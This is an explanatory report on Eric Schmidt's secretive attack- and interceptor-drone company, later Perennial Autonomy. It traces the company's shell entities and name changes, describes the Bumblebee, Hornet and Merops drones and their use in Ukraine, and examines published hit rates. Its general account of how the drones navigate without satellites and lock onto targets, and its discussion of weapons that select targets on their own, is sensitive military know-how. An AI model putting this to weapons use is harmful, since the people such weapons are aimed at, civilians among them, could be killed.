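# White Stork, Eric Schmidt's AI attack-drone company, and its testing in Ukraine

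## The company, its owner and its changing names

Perennial Autonomy is an American company that makes military drones with onboard artificial intelligence (AI). Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, launched it in 2023 and kept it largely out of public view for about two years. It came to notice in January 2024, when Forbes described a secret drone venture called White Stork. It was later called Project Eagle and Swift Beat, and the trade publication DRONELIFE (2026) dates its present name to early 2026. Its customers are Ukraine and, more recently, the US military. Army Times, in *Pentagon inks $500 million deal with Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone tech* (2026), places the company in California and lists three products: Merops, which launches interceptor drones; Bumblebee, a small four-rotor drone; and Hornet, a medium-range strike drone.

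White Stork began with one-way attack drones, also called kamikaze drones, which carry explosives and destroy themselves when they hit their targets. The small ones cost about $400, according to a newspaper column by Schmidt that Gizmodo cited in *Former Google CEO Gets Into the AI-Powered Kamikaze Drone Business*. A pilot usually steers these first-person-view (FPV) drones using live video from an onboard camera, and the radio link is their weak point. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both jam drones by drowning out this link or the satellite navigation signal, which sends them astray. In the Milken Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025), a transcript of an onstage interview, Schmidt said that Russian forces "block everything" and that most American weapons fail under such conditions. White Stork planned to build a cheap drone that could still find its target by camera and software after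 jamming had cut it off.

The company later turned to defence as well. Its Merops system uses interceptor drones to destroy other drones in flight. The main target is the Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design that Russia builds and launches at Ukraine in large numbers.

### Eric Schmidt

When Schmidt took over at Google in 2001, the search engine had a few hundred employees and made hardly any money (Knight, 2023, *Eric Schmidt Is Building the Perfect AI War-Fighting Machine*). He was chief executive until 2011 and stepped away from Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2017. From 2016 to 2020 he was the first chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on new technology. From 2018 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise lawmakers and the president. In its final report, the commission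 forecast that AI would change every domain of warfare.

Schmidt's involvement with Ukraine began in the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion. On 11 September 2022, the office of the President of Ukraine announced in *Andriy Yermak met with the American businessman in the field of IT* (2022) that Schmidt had met Yermak, the head of that office, and the defence minister, Oleksiy Reznikov. They discussed technology that might help Ukraine retake occupied territory. Defence Blog traces the drone venture to his meetings that month in *Eric Schmidt's drone killer is now protecting U.S. troops in Germany*.

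Schmidt went to the front line in 2023, and that summer he was in Kyiv with Sebastian Thrun, a co-founder of Google's experimental laboratory X. They met the minister of strategic industries and the first deputy prime minister there, according to Kulakova in *Former Google CEO and Tech Titan Eric Schmidt is Testing AI-Powered Drones*. Separately from his spending on his own company, Schmidt put $10 million into D3, a fund for Ukrainian defence start-ups, as Scroll.media reported in *Eric Schmidt Builds Drone Interceptor That Most Often Shoots Down Shaheds*. In the Milken Institute interview, he said that he had twice come under bombardment near the front and that drones now made it impossible for him to go near it.

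### Shell companies and new names, 2023–2024

Nearly everything the public learned about White Stork in 2024 came from Forbes. Other outlets mostly repeated its reporting, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The first Forbes report appeared in early January. According to a 9 January summary by the drone news site DroneXL, Schmidt was working with Thrun on a confidential project to build battlefield drones as an American counterpart to Chinese models. Forbes did not yet have the company's name, a timetable or the names of any other collaborators.

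The second report, two weeks later, gave the company's name. *Eric Schmidt's White Stork develops AI-powered kamikaze drones for Ukraine* (2024), an entry in the OECD's automated database of AI incidents, dates that report to 23 January. Gizmodo reported that White Stork was named after Ukraine's national bird and hoped to sell its drones to the Ukrainian war effort.

This second report also described some of the company's paperwork. Schmidt's side had filed registration documents in August 2023 through several limited liability companies, according to the Ukrainian technology site AIN.UA, although its article also confuses the start-up with an unrelated Beirut software firm of the same name. The main company was first called Swift Beat Holdings and was renamed White Stork in September 2023, as DroneXL reported in *Ex-Google CEO Embarks on a High-Tech Military Venture with AI Drones* (2024).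 The group also included Volya Robotics OÜ, an Estonian private limited company named after the Ukrainian word for "freedom" or "will". Gizmodo, again following Forbes, described it as a shell company with Schmidt as a beneficiary and an employee of his family office, the private firm that manages his wealth, as its only board member.

This arrangement hid the venture because many US states do not require a limited liability company to name its owners in public filings. Someone who came across one of these companies would have found neither Schmidt's name nor any mention of weapons. The work was also spread over several companies, so no single filing described all of it. Even so, by late January 2024 HotHardware was calling White Stork's existence "an open secret" in *Former Google CEO Allegedly Developing Suicide Attack Drones For Ukraine War*.

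Schmidt's team then changed the name again, to Project Eagle, in February 2024, according to Inside Unmanned Systems in *Pentagon Awards $500M to Perennial Autonomy for Counter-Drone Interceptors Proven in Ukraine*. The change came within weeks of the second Forbes report, and DroneXL says domain registration records are consistent with the date. Kulakova attributes the change to the publicity, which she says also led Schmidt to speed up development. The timing makes that explanation for the new name plausible, but the domain records can't confirm the motive.

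Forbes published a third, more detailed report in June 2024. According to Business Insider's summary of it, Project Eagle, based in Menlo Park in Silicon Valley, had hired about a dozen people over several months from Apple, SpaceX, Google, the federal government, Schmidt's nonprofit Schmidt Futures and other employers. DroneXL named one recruit as Hendrik Dahlkamp, a former machine-learning manager at Apple, and reported that the company was also recruiting at universities and AI hackathons, some of them hosted by Schmidt. Inside Unmanned Systems later included Will Roper, formerly the Pentagon's innovation chief, in its account of the team.

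Reports disagree about Thrun's role. Those that follow Forbes call him an adviser, while others, including the Indian magazine BW Businessworld, call him a co-founder.

The June report also said the company was testing AI-guided drones at Hillspire, Schmidt's family office in California, and in Ukraine, where unnamed sources said it was working with the defence ministry. The ministry had not commented, and a representative for Schmidt declined to. By then, Merops and Aurelian Industries had been added to the list of associated companies, which already included Swift Beat and Volya Robotics.

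Schmidt had already described the venture to students in a lecture at Stanford University in April 2024. He said that Russian tank fire on apartment buildings had driven him to act, that he and Thrun had started a company to bring AI and cheap robotics to the war, and that he was now a "licensed arms dealer". Euromaidan Press, in *Former Google CEO becomes "licensed arms dealer" to support Ukraine*, also reported him saying that he was doing the work privately but with government support, and that the technology would go straight to Ukraine. The lecture became news only in August, and much of the attention then went to his other remarks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt advised students to steal TikTok's IP*, led with Schmidt's advice on copying a rival's product and his complaints about remote work.

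### From Swift Beat to Perennial Autonomy

As late as May 2025, Schmidt discussed the drone war at length before an audience without naming his company. The Milken Institute introduced him as the head of Relativity Space, a rocket maker. While describing the unmanned boats he would build to protect Taiwan, he said, "I don't run a company in this space." He may have meant only boats, which would make the remark accurate, but a listener could easily have taken it to cover drones in general.

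Two months later, on 3 July, the office of the President of Ukraine announced in *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025) that Schmidt, as chief executive of Swift Beat, LLC, had signed a production memorandum in Denmark with Ukraine's defence minister, with President Volodymyr Zelenskyy present. The announcement described Swift Beat as an American company with a significant presence in Ukraine that tested its drones on Ukrainian territory. The Ukrainian government had now publicly stated both Schmidt's role and the testing, which Forbes had reported a year earlier from sources and filings.

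In the press, Khomenko's *Ex-Google CEO's Covert Drone Company to Supply Ukraine With AI Weapons* identified Swift Beat as the company that had once used the name White Stork. Trimble, in *Ukraine Partners With Eric Schmidt To Mass-Produce Drones*, still described it as a "secretive drone manufacturing company".

In November 2025, a NATO official confirmed to the defence publisher Janes that Schmidt had founded Project Eagle. The same month, Rozouvan's *Project Eagle's Merops C-UAS used in Ukraine for over 18 months* used that name for the maker of Merops, so the names Project Eagle and Swift Beat were both in use in 2025.

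The US Army was using the company's present name, Perennial Autonomy, by 6 February 2026, when it announced an agreement with the company, according to Rozouvan's *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*. On 26 March, an Army article, Hepburn's *G‑TEAD Delivers Rapid Counter‑Drone Capability to NATO's Eastern Flank* (2026), referred to "Perennial Autonomy (formerly Project Eagle)". The Insider's *General AI* (2026) instead gives the previous name as Swift Beat.

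| Date | Name | Source for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Until September 2023 | Swift Beat Holdings | DroneXL, relaying Forbes |
| September 2023 | White Stork | DroneXL, relaying Forbes |
| February 2024 | Project Eagle | Inside Unmanned Systems for the month; DroneXL for the domain records |
| July 2025 | Swift Beat, LLC | President of Ukraine for Schmidt's post; Khomenko for the tie to White Stork |
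| By February 2026 | Perennial Autonomy | Hepburn for the tie to Project Eagle; The Insider for the tie to Swift Beat |

These names overlapped rather than replacing one another in turn. Swift Beat was the first name, but it was still on the list of associated companies in June 2024 and appeared on the 2025 memorandum. Project Eagle was most likely a label for the whole undertaking and Swift Beat one of the legal entities within it, in which case both accounts of Perennial Autonomy's former name would be correct. Defence Blog describes a similar arrangement, in which Project Eagle is an initiative that works through Perennial Autonomy ("also known as" Swift Beat), Aurelian Industries and Volya Robotics. However, its source is a directory of the Ukrainian drone industry, not a corporate filing.

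### Ownership, money and the reasons for secrecy

The Estonian company is the best-documented part of the structure, but the sources differ on its place in it. Khomenko reported that Volya Robotics, registered in Tallinn, owned Swift Beat and that Schmidt was its sole beneficiary. Datreal's *Gary Adrian Hobart*, a profile of a board member that draws on register data from 2026, confirms that Volya Robotics is still active and connects it to Schmidt, his wife Wendy Schmidt and Swift Beat LLC, but doesn't state in what capacity. If Swift Beat is listed there as a shareholder, the American company is the parent and the Estonian company is the subsidiary. Schmidt is behind both companies in either version, but where an outsider should look for the accounts depends on which company is the parent.

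Datreal lists Volya Robotics, in Tallinn, with revenue of about €0 and no employees, while the group was delivering drones by the thousand. The sales must therefore pass through other entities, most likely the American ones. The company has not disclosed how much Schmidt has invested, whether anyone else holds a stake, or what it earns or loses. Its government customers have disclosed contract values, beginning with a $5.2 million agreement in early 2026. Schmidt's current role is also unclear. Ukraine's presidency called him chief executive of Swift Beat in 2025, but 2026 coverage tends to call him a founder or, as in The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*, a backer.

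Other details come from unnamed sources, including Janes's confirmation that Schmidt founded Project Eagle, which fits the other evidence well. In April 2026, "a source close to the company" also told Janes how much the Bumblebee does without its operator. Perennial Autonomy had been silent, but it issued a statement in its own name when the Pentagon announced its $500 million contract in May 2026.

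The available explanations for why Schmidt hid the venture come from others. In January 2024, DroneXL considered discretion understandable given the project's "delicate geopolitical implications", but this was the site's own guess. In July 2025, the Ukrainian newspaper Ekonomichna Pravda withheld the model names of his drones for security reasons, as Militarnyi reported in *9 out of 10 Shaheds Shot Down in Ukraine Attributed to Interceptors*. This is an ordinary wartime precaution, since Russian engineers who know which drone they face can look for ways to defeat it. Security explains the silence about designs and test sites, but it explains less well the use of a shell company with a family-office employee as its only director, because that concealed the owner rather than the weapon.

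## How the drones find and hit their targets

The pilot of an FPV drone needs a radio link until impact, but the link often fails just before then. As the drone drops towards its target, hills, buildings and trees can come between it and the pilot's antenna. Some Russian vehicles also carry jammers, as George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, pointed out in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a republished France 24 article. A jammer broadcasts on the drone's frequencies at much higher power than the pilot's transmitter. Kirichenko (2024), in *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields*, reported that Ukrainian soldiers could lose their signal within a mile of flight. Pilots can hop between frequencies to avoid jamming, but some jammers use algorithms that predict the pattern.

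Both armies have turned to fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable that radio jamming can't affect. Perennial Autonomy instead relies on terminal guidance, software that steers the drone through the last part of its attack without a pilot. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) said that Russia had placed jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, which made it hard to keep contact with a drone after launch. A drone that loses contact this early must find its own way to the target area before terminal guidance can take over.

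### A Bumblebee attack from launch to impact

Much of what is publicly known about the Bumblebee comes from a December 2025 New York Times Magazine investigation by C.J. Chivers. DroneXL summarised its findings, including the contents of a company sales pamphlet that Chivers had obtained.

The drone begins by navigating without satellites, using visual-inertial odometry. A camera films the ground while software measures how far fixed features, such as the corner of a field, shift from one image to the next. Motion sensors record each turn and change of speed. Together, these measurements give an estimate of the drone's distance and direction from its starting point. The method needs no outside signal, so there is no signal to jam, but small errors add up over a long flight. The Hornet uses a related method that can correct such errors by comparing the terrain below with stored maps, according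 to Forces News' *Hornet drones on the hunt for targets*.

When the Bumblebee reaches its search area, recognition software highlights possible targets on the pilot's screen. The pamphlet advertises that the software can find foot soldiers, bunkers, vehicles and other drones before the pilot does. Engineers train this kind of software on many example images, and it then sorts new shapes by their resemblance to those examples. Fedir Martynov, who heads a Ukrainian drone development centre, told Kirichenko that the main bottleneck was footage of things like moving tanks and troops, rather than the algorithm.

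The pilot then chooses a target. DroneXL reported that company engineers told Ukrainians a person must designate the target before a Bumblebee attacks. In April 2026 a source close to the company told Rozouvan the same thing and called the drone "intentionally built to not be fully autonomous".

At the handover, the software locks onto the chosen target and takes over the steering. The farther from the target this happens, the less the drone depends on its link. For Underdog, a guidance module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sells for other drones, this distance grew from 400 metres in early versions to 2,000 metres by summer 2025, according to DroneXL.

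During the final approach, the software finds the target in each new camera image, calculates how far off course the drone is and corrects the steering until impact. It can follow a moving vehicle as long as it can distinguish it from its surroundings. The camera and processor are on board, so the process continues if the drone loses contact with its pilot. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, another summary of the same investigation, reports that a Bumblebee cut off from its pilot can still dive and hit its target.

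A newer model, Bumblebee V2, uses the same method against other drones, bringing them down by colliding with them, according to Military Times' *US Army to debut FPV Bumblebee V2 drone interceptor next month* (2026). Its software also helps to control speed in the last phase of flight. In Janes' *Bumblebee V2 UAS incorporates upgrades for air-to-air intercepts* (2026), a senior US soldier called this the hardest part for any operator to master.

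### What the software adds: an example

To take an example with invented numbers, if the link lasts for the whole approach in 30% of attacks, and a pilot who still has a link hits the target 70% of the time, then 21% of attacks succeed (0.30 × 0.70).

If software could complete 70% of attacks with or without a link, the success rate would rise from 21% to 70%. The whole gain would come from no longer needing the link, since the software aims no better than the pilot did. Better aim alone would add much less. A system that hit 90% of the time when the link held, but failed without it, would succeed in only 27% of attacks.

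The software helps less where jamming is weak. If the link survived 90% of approaches, the pilot alone would succeed 63% of the time, and the software would add only seven percentage points. It also helps less if drones lose contact before the pilot has chosen a target. If only 60% of drones still had a link at the handover, the software would succeed in 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% of attacks. Letting the software choose the target as well could raise the success rate back towards 70%, so an army under heavy jamming has a practical reason to take that choice away from the pilot.

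### Who selects the target

The US Department of Defense classifies these weapons mainly by who selects the target. Its Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention" once a person switches it on, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Some "fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous, even though nobody steers them after launch.

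Under the directive, a weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous even if a person can override it, in which case it is called "operator-supervised". The Congressional Research Service describes the human as "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one.

Under the US Department of Defense's directive, a drone that flies the last two kilometres on its own can count as semi-autonomous if a person picked the target. The 2012 edition also barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft from selecting a new target after losing communications. These rules don't bind Ukrainian forces, only American ones.

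The two definitions can overlap, because the first depends on what a weapon can do and the second on what it is intended to do. A drone with an autonomous mode that its crew never uses could meet both. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treats a weapon as autonomous if it is both able and authorised to select and attack targets by itself. The article also reports that in 2026 the White House ordered a review of the directive within 90 days.

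The company describes Bumblebee as semi-autonomous. The V2 tests in July 2026 fit that description, since Janes reported that operators still tried to lock onto the target themselves. However, Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* (2026) describes software meant to detect and ram small drones autonomously, so the interceptor version may not remain semi-autonomous.

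Ukrainian crews describe using the Hornet as a semi-autonomous weapon, but it may be able to attack without an operator. Okunev (2026), in *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*, spent several days with a crew and saw the operator confirm each target and place a cursor over it before the software took over. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps said that the AI could recognise and attack a target without an operator, but that his unit's policy left the decision to a person. He was answering a question about both the Hornet and another drone, the Darts, and his unit modifies its aircraft, so his answer may not describe the Hornet as the company delivers it.

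Barros also said that the Hornet could select a target without a connection to its pilot, but added that the exact role of AI was unclear. Perennial Autonomy declined to comment on the subject to France 24. In April, Rozouvan's source said the company does not support fully autonomous target selection or engagement. That position is hard to reconcile with the Azov officer's description, if the description applies to the standard Hornet. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, classes the Hornet as semi-autonomous.

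Radar and cameras on the ground detect an incoming drone and pass its position to the Merops interceptor. According to *Pentagon Backs AI Counter-Drone Startup with $500 Million Deal* (Magill, 2026), a person can fly the interceptor, or it can fly itself and home in on its target when jamming has cut off radio and satellite signals. Merops is semi-autonomous if a person assigns it a particular Shahed, and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon if the system chooses the target while a person supervises. The Pentagon's 2012 directive allowed supervised weapons to defend bases against sudden or mass attacks, as long as they did not select people as targets.

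All three aircraft are more capable than the drones that the Institute for the Study of War assessed in June 2025. The institute distinguished drones with narrow machine-learning functions, such as navigation, image recognition and locking onto a target, from drones with fuller AI that could select targets and adapt to events without an operator. It found that neither army was then using either kind at scale.

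That finding is now out of date. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), published in May, describes the Hornet as one of the new weapons that contributed to Ukraine's advantage in strikes behind the front. By September, a defence source was saying that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting, according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026). Full autonomy is less certain. Russian military bloggers cited in the May assessment feared that Ukraine might fully automate the Hornet within six to twelve months, which implies they did not think it had already done so.

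### Range, payload and price

Published ranges for the Hornet differ widely, partly because they describe different versions. The company pamphlet advertised more than 90 miles (about 145 km). Later press reports, including *Ex-Google CEO is key to Ukraine's most formidable drone weapon to date* (Udinmwen, 2026), give about 200 km. The Azov officer said the basic model reaches only 50 km and his unit's modified drones up to 250 km. He did not explain the lower figure, which may reflect the range of the standard radio link rather than that of the aircraft.

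The payload figures are easier to reconcile. The pamphlet gives 11 pounds (about 5 kg), and France 24 gave 4.5 kg. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which draws on Russian studies of wreckage, lists a warhead of up to 4.5 kg within a total payload of up to 5 kg.

| Aircraft | Detail | Published figure | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee | Task | Attack and reconnaissance; V2 also intercepts small drones | Janes, July 2026 |
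| Bumblebee | Range and payload | Not given | Magill, May 2026; Janes, July 2026 |
| Bumblebee | Price | Withheld during negotiations | Janes, July 2026 |
| Hornet | Task | Strikes on vehicles and supplies behind the front | The War Zone, 2026 |
| Hornet | Range | Over 90 miles (145 km) | Company pamphlet, via DroneXL, January 2026 |
| Hornet | Range | Over 200 km | Rozouvan, September 2026 |
| Hornet | Payload | 11 lb (5 kg) | Company pamphlet, via DroneXL, January 2026 |
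| Hornet | Price | About $5,000 | Udinmwen, June 2026 |
| Hornet | Price | $6,000 | Modern Ghana, 2026 |
| Merops interceptor | Task | Ramming Shaheds and other drones | Magill, May 2026 |
| Merops interceptor | Range | 5–20 km | Magill, May 2026 |
| Merops interceptor | Payload | Not given | Magill, May 2026 |
| Merops interceptor | Price | About $15,000 | Magill, May 2026 |

### Where the method can fail

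At the July 2026 test of Bumblebee V2 in Georgia, Janes found that the software still did not always recognise targets accurately, and watched one drone lock onto a target at low altitude and then lose it. An operator said the software had more trouble picking out a drone against trees than against the sky. Several interceptors narrowly missed their targets before hitting them. The targets were small and airborne, so the test gives little indication of how well the software recognises a truck on a road.

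In a video that Forces News described, the Hornet's display changed from "Unknown" to a label for an armoured vehicle before the strike. Even a correct label shows only the type of vehicle, not who is inside it. This matters more for trucks, since civilians drive them too.

The software depends on how a target looks, which disguises and decoys exploit. Russian crews have painted trucks in black and white stripes to confuse the Hornet. A Hornet operator told Okunev that the Russians should "definitely keep doing it", apparently implying that it doesn't help, but he would have had good reason to hide it if the paint worked. Similar targeting errors have happened with an older Russian drone, the Lancet-3. In footage from January 2024, one locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and struck a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

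The scene can also change after the handover. Shumlianskyi reports that the Hornet locks on from an average of 300 to 500 metres and dives at up to 200 km/h. At that speed, the dive takes about five to nine seconds, long enough for a driver to swerve or someone to walk into the blast area. Some Hornets have missed because the software did not allow for small obstacles. Others changed target and attacked infantry, though Shumlianskyi does not say whether a pilot or the software made the change.

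The delay can be much longer when a person approves a group of targets instead of a single vehicle. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that seem to belong to the original group.

Finally, a pilot who has lost the link to the drone cannot call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target, and may not even see the car. Under the current US directive, a weapon that cannot stay within its operator's intentions must end the attack or seek further instructions, according to the ICRC's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*. Without a link, the drone could only end the attack, and its software would have to detect the problem by itself.

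## Testing and use in Ukraine, and the sales that followed

### From prototypes to mass use, 2024–2026

In the Ukrainian tests that Forbes reported in June 2024, Schmidt's team collected comments from the personnel who tried the prototypes. According to Kulakova, one recent test had involved the 14th Separate Brigade, which specialises in drone warfare. Kulakova's account does not include the results.

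Sources differ on when the Merops interceptor entered combat. In November 2025 a NATO official told Rozouvan that Ukraine had been using it for more than a year and a half, or since about spring 2024. Scroll.media's sources said its use began in February or March 2025. They said Schmidt's team first showed the interceptors to Mykhailo Fedorov, a senior Ukrainian minister, and then gave them to several mobile units near Kyiv that had agreed to test them. Both could be right if a few crews flew early models in 2024 and wider use began the next year.

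Ukrainian units had flown the Bumblebee on more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, and pilots later spoke of thousands more, according to DroneXL's summary of the New York Times Magazine investigation. The summary describes two attacks. In January 2025, a Bumblebee flying autonomously stopped a Russian supply truck behind the front. In April, two Bumblebees attacked an armoured vehicle fitted with anti-drone protection, which kept moving after the first hit and stopped after the second. The drones could evidently hit moving and protected vehicles, but these two attacks don't show how often other flights failed.

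Two days after the April attack, the Center for Integrated Unmanned Solutions, a Russian drone developer, analysed a downed Bumblebee and nicknamed it "Marsianin" (Martian) because it assumed the drone descended from Ingenuity, NASA's Mars helicopter. The centre concluded that the drone could fly complex routes in radio silence, without satellite navigation or a pilot. A month later, Aleksandr Lyubimov of the Novorossiya Assistance Coordination Center, a volunteer group that supports Russian troops, published a 49-page study of the drone. He had traced one photograph of a Bumblebee to a Reddit user who found a broken one in the rubbish at a Michigan National Guard site. Lyubimov wrote that there were "no effective countermeasures" and that he expected none in the near future.

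These two studies are the best outside evidence on the Bumblebee's design, since both organisations had the hardware and no reason to flatter Schmidt, but wreckage can't show how often a drone hits its target. Both organisations also support the Russian war effort, and alarm about an enemy weapon can help them raise money. The lack of countermeasures applied mainly to jamming. Russian soldiers near Kupiansk and Kharkiv reported that jamming seemed to have no effect, but that they could still shoot the drones down. The developer's chief designer, Kuzyakin (2026), has since publicly accused Schmidt of trying out banned AI for killing people near the front, in *IPO на крови* ("An IPO on blood"), published in the newspaper Izvestia.

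### The promise of July 2025

The memorandum of 3 July 2025 set out plans for a far larger supply, with hundreds of thousands of drones that year and more in 2026. Ukraine would have priority and buy them at cost. The office of the President of Ukraine listed interceptors, medium-range strike drones, and quadcopters for reconnaissance, artillery spotting and logistics. It also mentioned plans for automated turrets and for interceptors that could stop cruise and ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat have signed a memorandum* gave the same figure for the number of drones.

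Zelenskyy called the document "a very serious contract" in the President of Ukraine's *Memorandum Between Ukraine and the U.S. Company Swift Beat, LLC* (2025), but much about it was unsettled. He said it would involve several companies, so the promised total may have included drones built by Ukrainian partners. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine signs major drone co-production deal with US Swift Beat* also quoted him as saying that the agreement "requires significant funding" and that he was counting on Denmark. The Pentagon had halted shipments of some air-defence missiles to Ukraine a day earlier, which gave him a strong reason to announce a large new source of interceptors.

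Neither side appears to have published a count of the drones delivered. The closest figure is from April 2026, when a source close to the company told Rozouvan that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces had received tens of thousands of Bumblebees over an undisclosed period. Ukraine had also used more than 10,000 Hornets by September 2026. Even if "tens of thousands" means nearly 100,000, the two figures total well under 200,000, the minimum for "hundreds of thousands".

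Interceptors probably did not make up the shortfall. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine (2026) put the country's output of interceptor drones over the past year at 100,000, with more than 20 Ukrainian companies making them. That total may exclude drones made abroad. The company therefore most likely missed the 2025 target, but the published figures are too incomplete to prove it.

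The Hornet became prominent only in 2026, when Ukrainian crews used it against the trucks and roads that supply Russian troops. In its pamphlet, the company planned to make more than 6,000 Hornets a month, so the 10,000 used by September would be less than two months of planned production. The number of those 10,000 that hit anything is unknown. According to Rozouvan, a source in Russia's security services confirmed that autonomously guided Ukrainian drones were striking targets inside Russia. That description fits the Hornet, but it also fits other models.

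### What the success figures count

The best-known figure for the Bumblebee, a direct-hit rate of over 70% with terminal guidance, comes from the company's sales pamphlet. DroneXL repeats the figure without saying whether it is a share of all drones launched, of those that reached the target area, or only of those that locked onto a target. If 100 drones took off, 60 locked on and 42 hit, the rate would be 70% counted from lock-on but 42% counted from launch. No one has published an independent check of the figure.

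The closest thing to an outside test was the July 2026 trial of the Bumblebee V2 in Georgia, where the drone had a different task, ramming small drones. Janes gave no overall hit rate. Sergeant Major Kellen Rowley of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone agency, said the results showed "marked improvement" but that the technology was "definitely not there yet". The pilots were experienced Army Rangers, and Rowley wanted novices to fly the next trial because he thought the drone's main value was that it didn't need a skilled pilot.

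The highest hit rate reported for Merops is up to 95%, a figure that came from Fedorov. He was well placed to know, but he belonged to the government that used the system and had told Forbes that Schmidt was "a legend". "Up to" makes 95% a best result, perhaps from one unit or one period, rather than an average. It is also unclear whether he was counting Shaheds or interceptors. If a crew launched three interceptors at each of 20 Shaheds and brought down 19, it would have stopped 95% of the Shaheds, but only 32% of its interceptors would have made a kill.

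Crews have good reason to accept a low success rate per interceptor. In The Star's *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026), a crew commander said that using 50 drones to bring down one Shahed would be worth it. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council puts the mission success rate for interceptor drones in general at over 60%. Merops may well do better, but Fedorov's maximum figure doesn't show by how much.

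#### Cost and number of interceptions

A US Army spokesman, Major Nicholas Chopp, told Rozouvan in November 2025 that Merops had destroyed about $200 million worth of Shaheds with about $15 million worth of interceptors. He did not say how many Shaheds it had destroyed, but said an interceptor cost around 10% as much as a Shahed.

His numbers are inconsistent. Each interception uses at least one interceptor, so at that price ratio $15 million of interceptors could destroy at most $150 million of Shaheds, even if none missed. Magill's prices, $15,000 for an interceptor and $30,000 to $50,000 for a Shahed, lower the maximum to $50 million. Merops can still cost less than the drones it destroys, but the ratio is two or three to one before counting misses, rather than 13 to one.

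Press counts of Merops interceptions have grown quickly. UNITED24 Media's *Secret Merops Counter-Drone System Behind 1000 Shahed Kills in Ukraine* reported more than 1,000 Shaheds shot down. By May 2026 the count was more than 4,000 Russian drones, according to Militarnyi's *More Than 4,000 Downed Russian Drones Prompt Merops Production in Germany* (2026), which drew on the Wall Street Journal. The later count may include drones other than Shaheds. The increase is plausible, since a Ukrainian rival, the P1-Sun, shot down more than 3,000 Shaheds in less than four months of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026).

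Outsiders have almost no way to check the Merops count. In June 2026 Ukraine's 427th regiment posted a night-vision clip of an interceptor closing on an attack drone. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, believed it was the first public video of Merops attacking a Shahed. C4ISRNet's *Video shows a Ukrainian unit running down a Russian Shahed* (2026) pointed out that the regiment also flies Ukrainian interceptors and did not specify which interceptor it had used.

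The company's restrictions partly explain the lack of footage. For LB.ua's *Сам дрон це лише патрон* (2026) ("The drone itself is only a cartridge"), reporters visited crews in training but could not photograph the interceptor up close or show how it launches. The training came through Dignitas, a Ukrainian charity. Its project manager named Merops as a good example and complained that other manufacturers had asked for help testing interceptors that could barely fly. His praise is useful because he could compare Merops with rival products, although he was also working under the manufacturer's conditions.

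#### The 90% claim

In July 2025 the newspaper Ekonomichna Pravda reported, without naming its sources, that Schmidt's interceptors accounted for about 90% of the Shaheds that drones had shot down. Militarnyi's article repeated the claim accurately, but its headline credited the interceptors with "9 out of 10 Shaheds Shot Down in Ukraine", a much larger claim because it also counts Shaheds shot down by other means.

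In a hypothetical case where Russia launched 1,000 Shaheds and drones brought down 200 of them, the company's 90% share of those 200 would be 180, or 18% of all the Shaheds launched. The other 800 would either get through or be stopped by guns, missiles, aircraft or jamming.

Interceptor drones' share of downed Shahed-type drones has since risen to about 40%, from around 25% in winter, To Vima reported, citing Yuriy Cherevashenko, a senior air force commander. If Schmidt's interceptors still made 90% of those interceptions, they would account for 36% of all downed Shaheds.

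Merops can't still have accounted for 90% of the Shaheds shot down by interceptor drones in 2026. If the P1-Sun's 3,000 made up all of the remaining 10%, interceptor drones would have shot down 30,000 Shaheds between January and late April. Russia launched about 6,500 long-range drones in March, according to The Star, and four months at that rate is only 26,000. The 90% figure may have been true in mid-2025, when fewer rivals were in wide use. By March 2026, FPRI's *Better Late Than Never* (2026) credited each of several interceptors, including the Ukrainian Sting and the Octopus, with well over 1,000 kills. Merops was still on a Forbes Ukraine list of the five most effective interceptors, cited by Euromaidan Press.

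An official adviser told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine brings down up to 90% of incoming Shaheds, but that is a separate 90% figure, covering all its defences together. It is close to The Star's numbers for March, when more than 1,000 of 6,500 drones got through.

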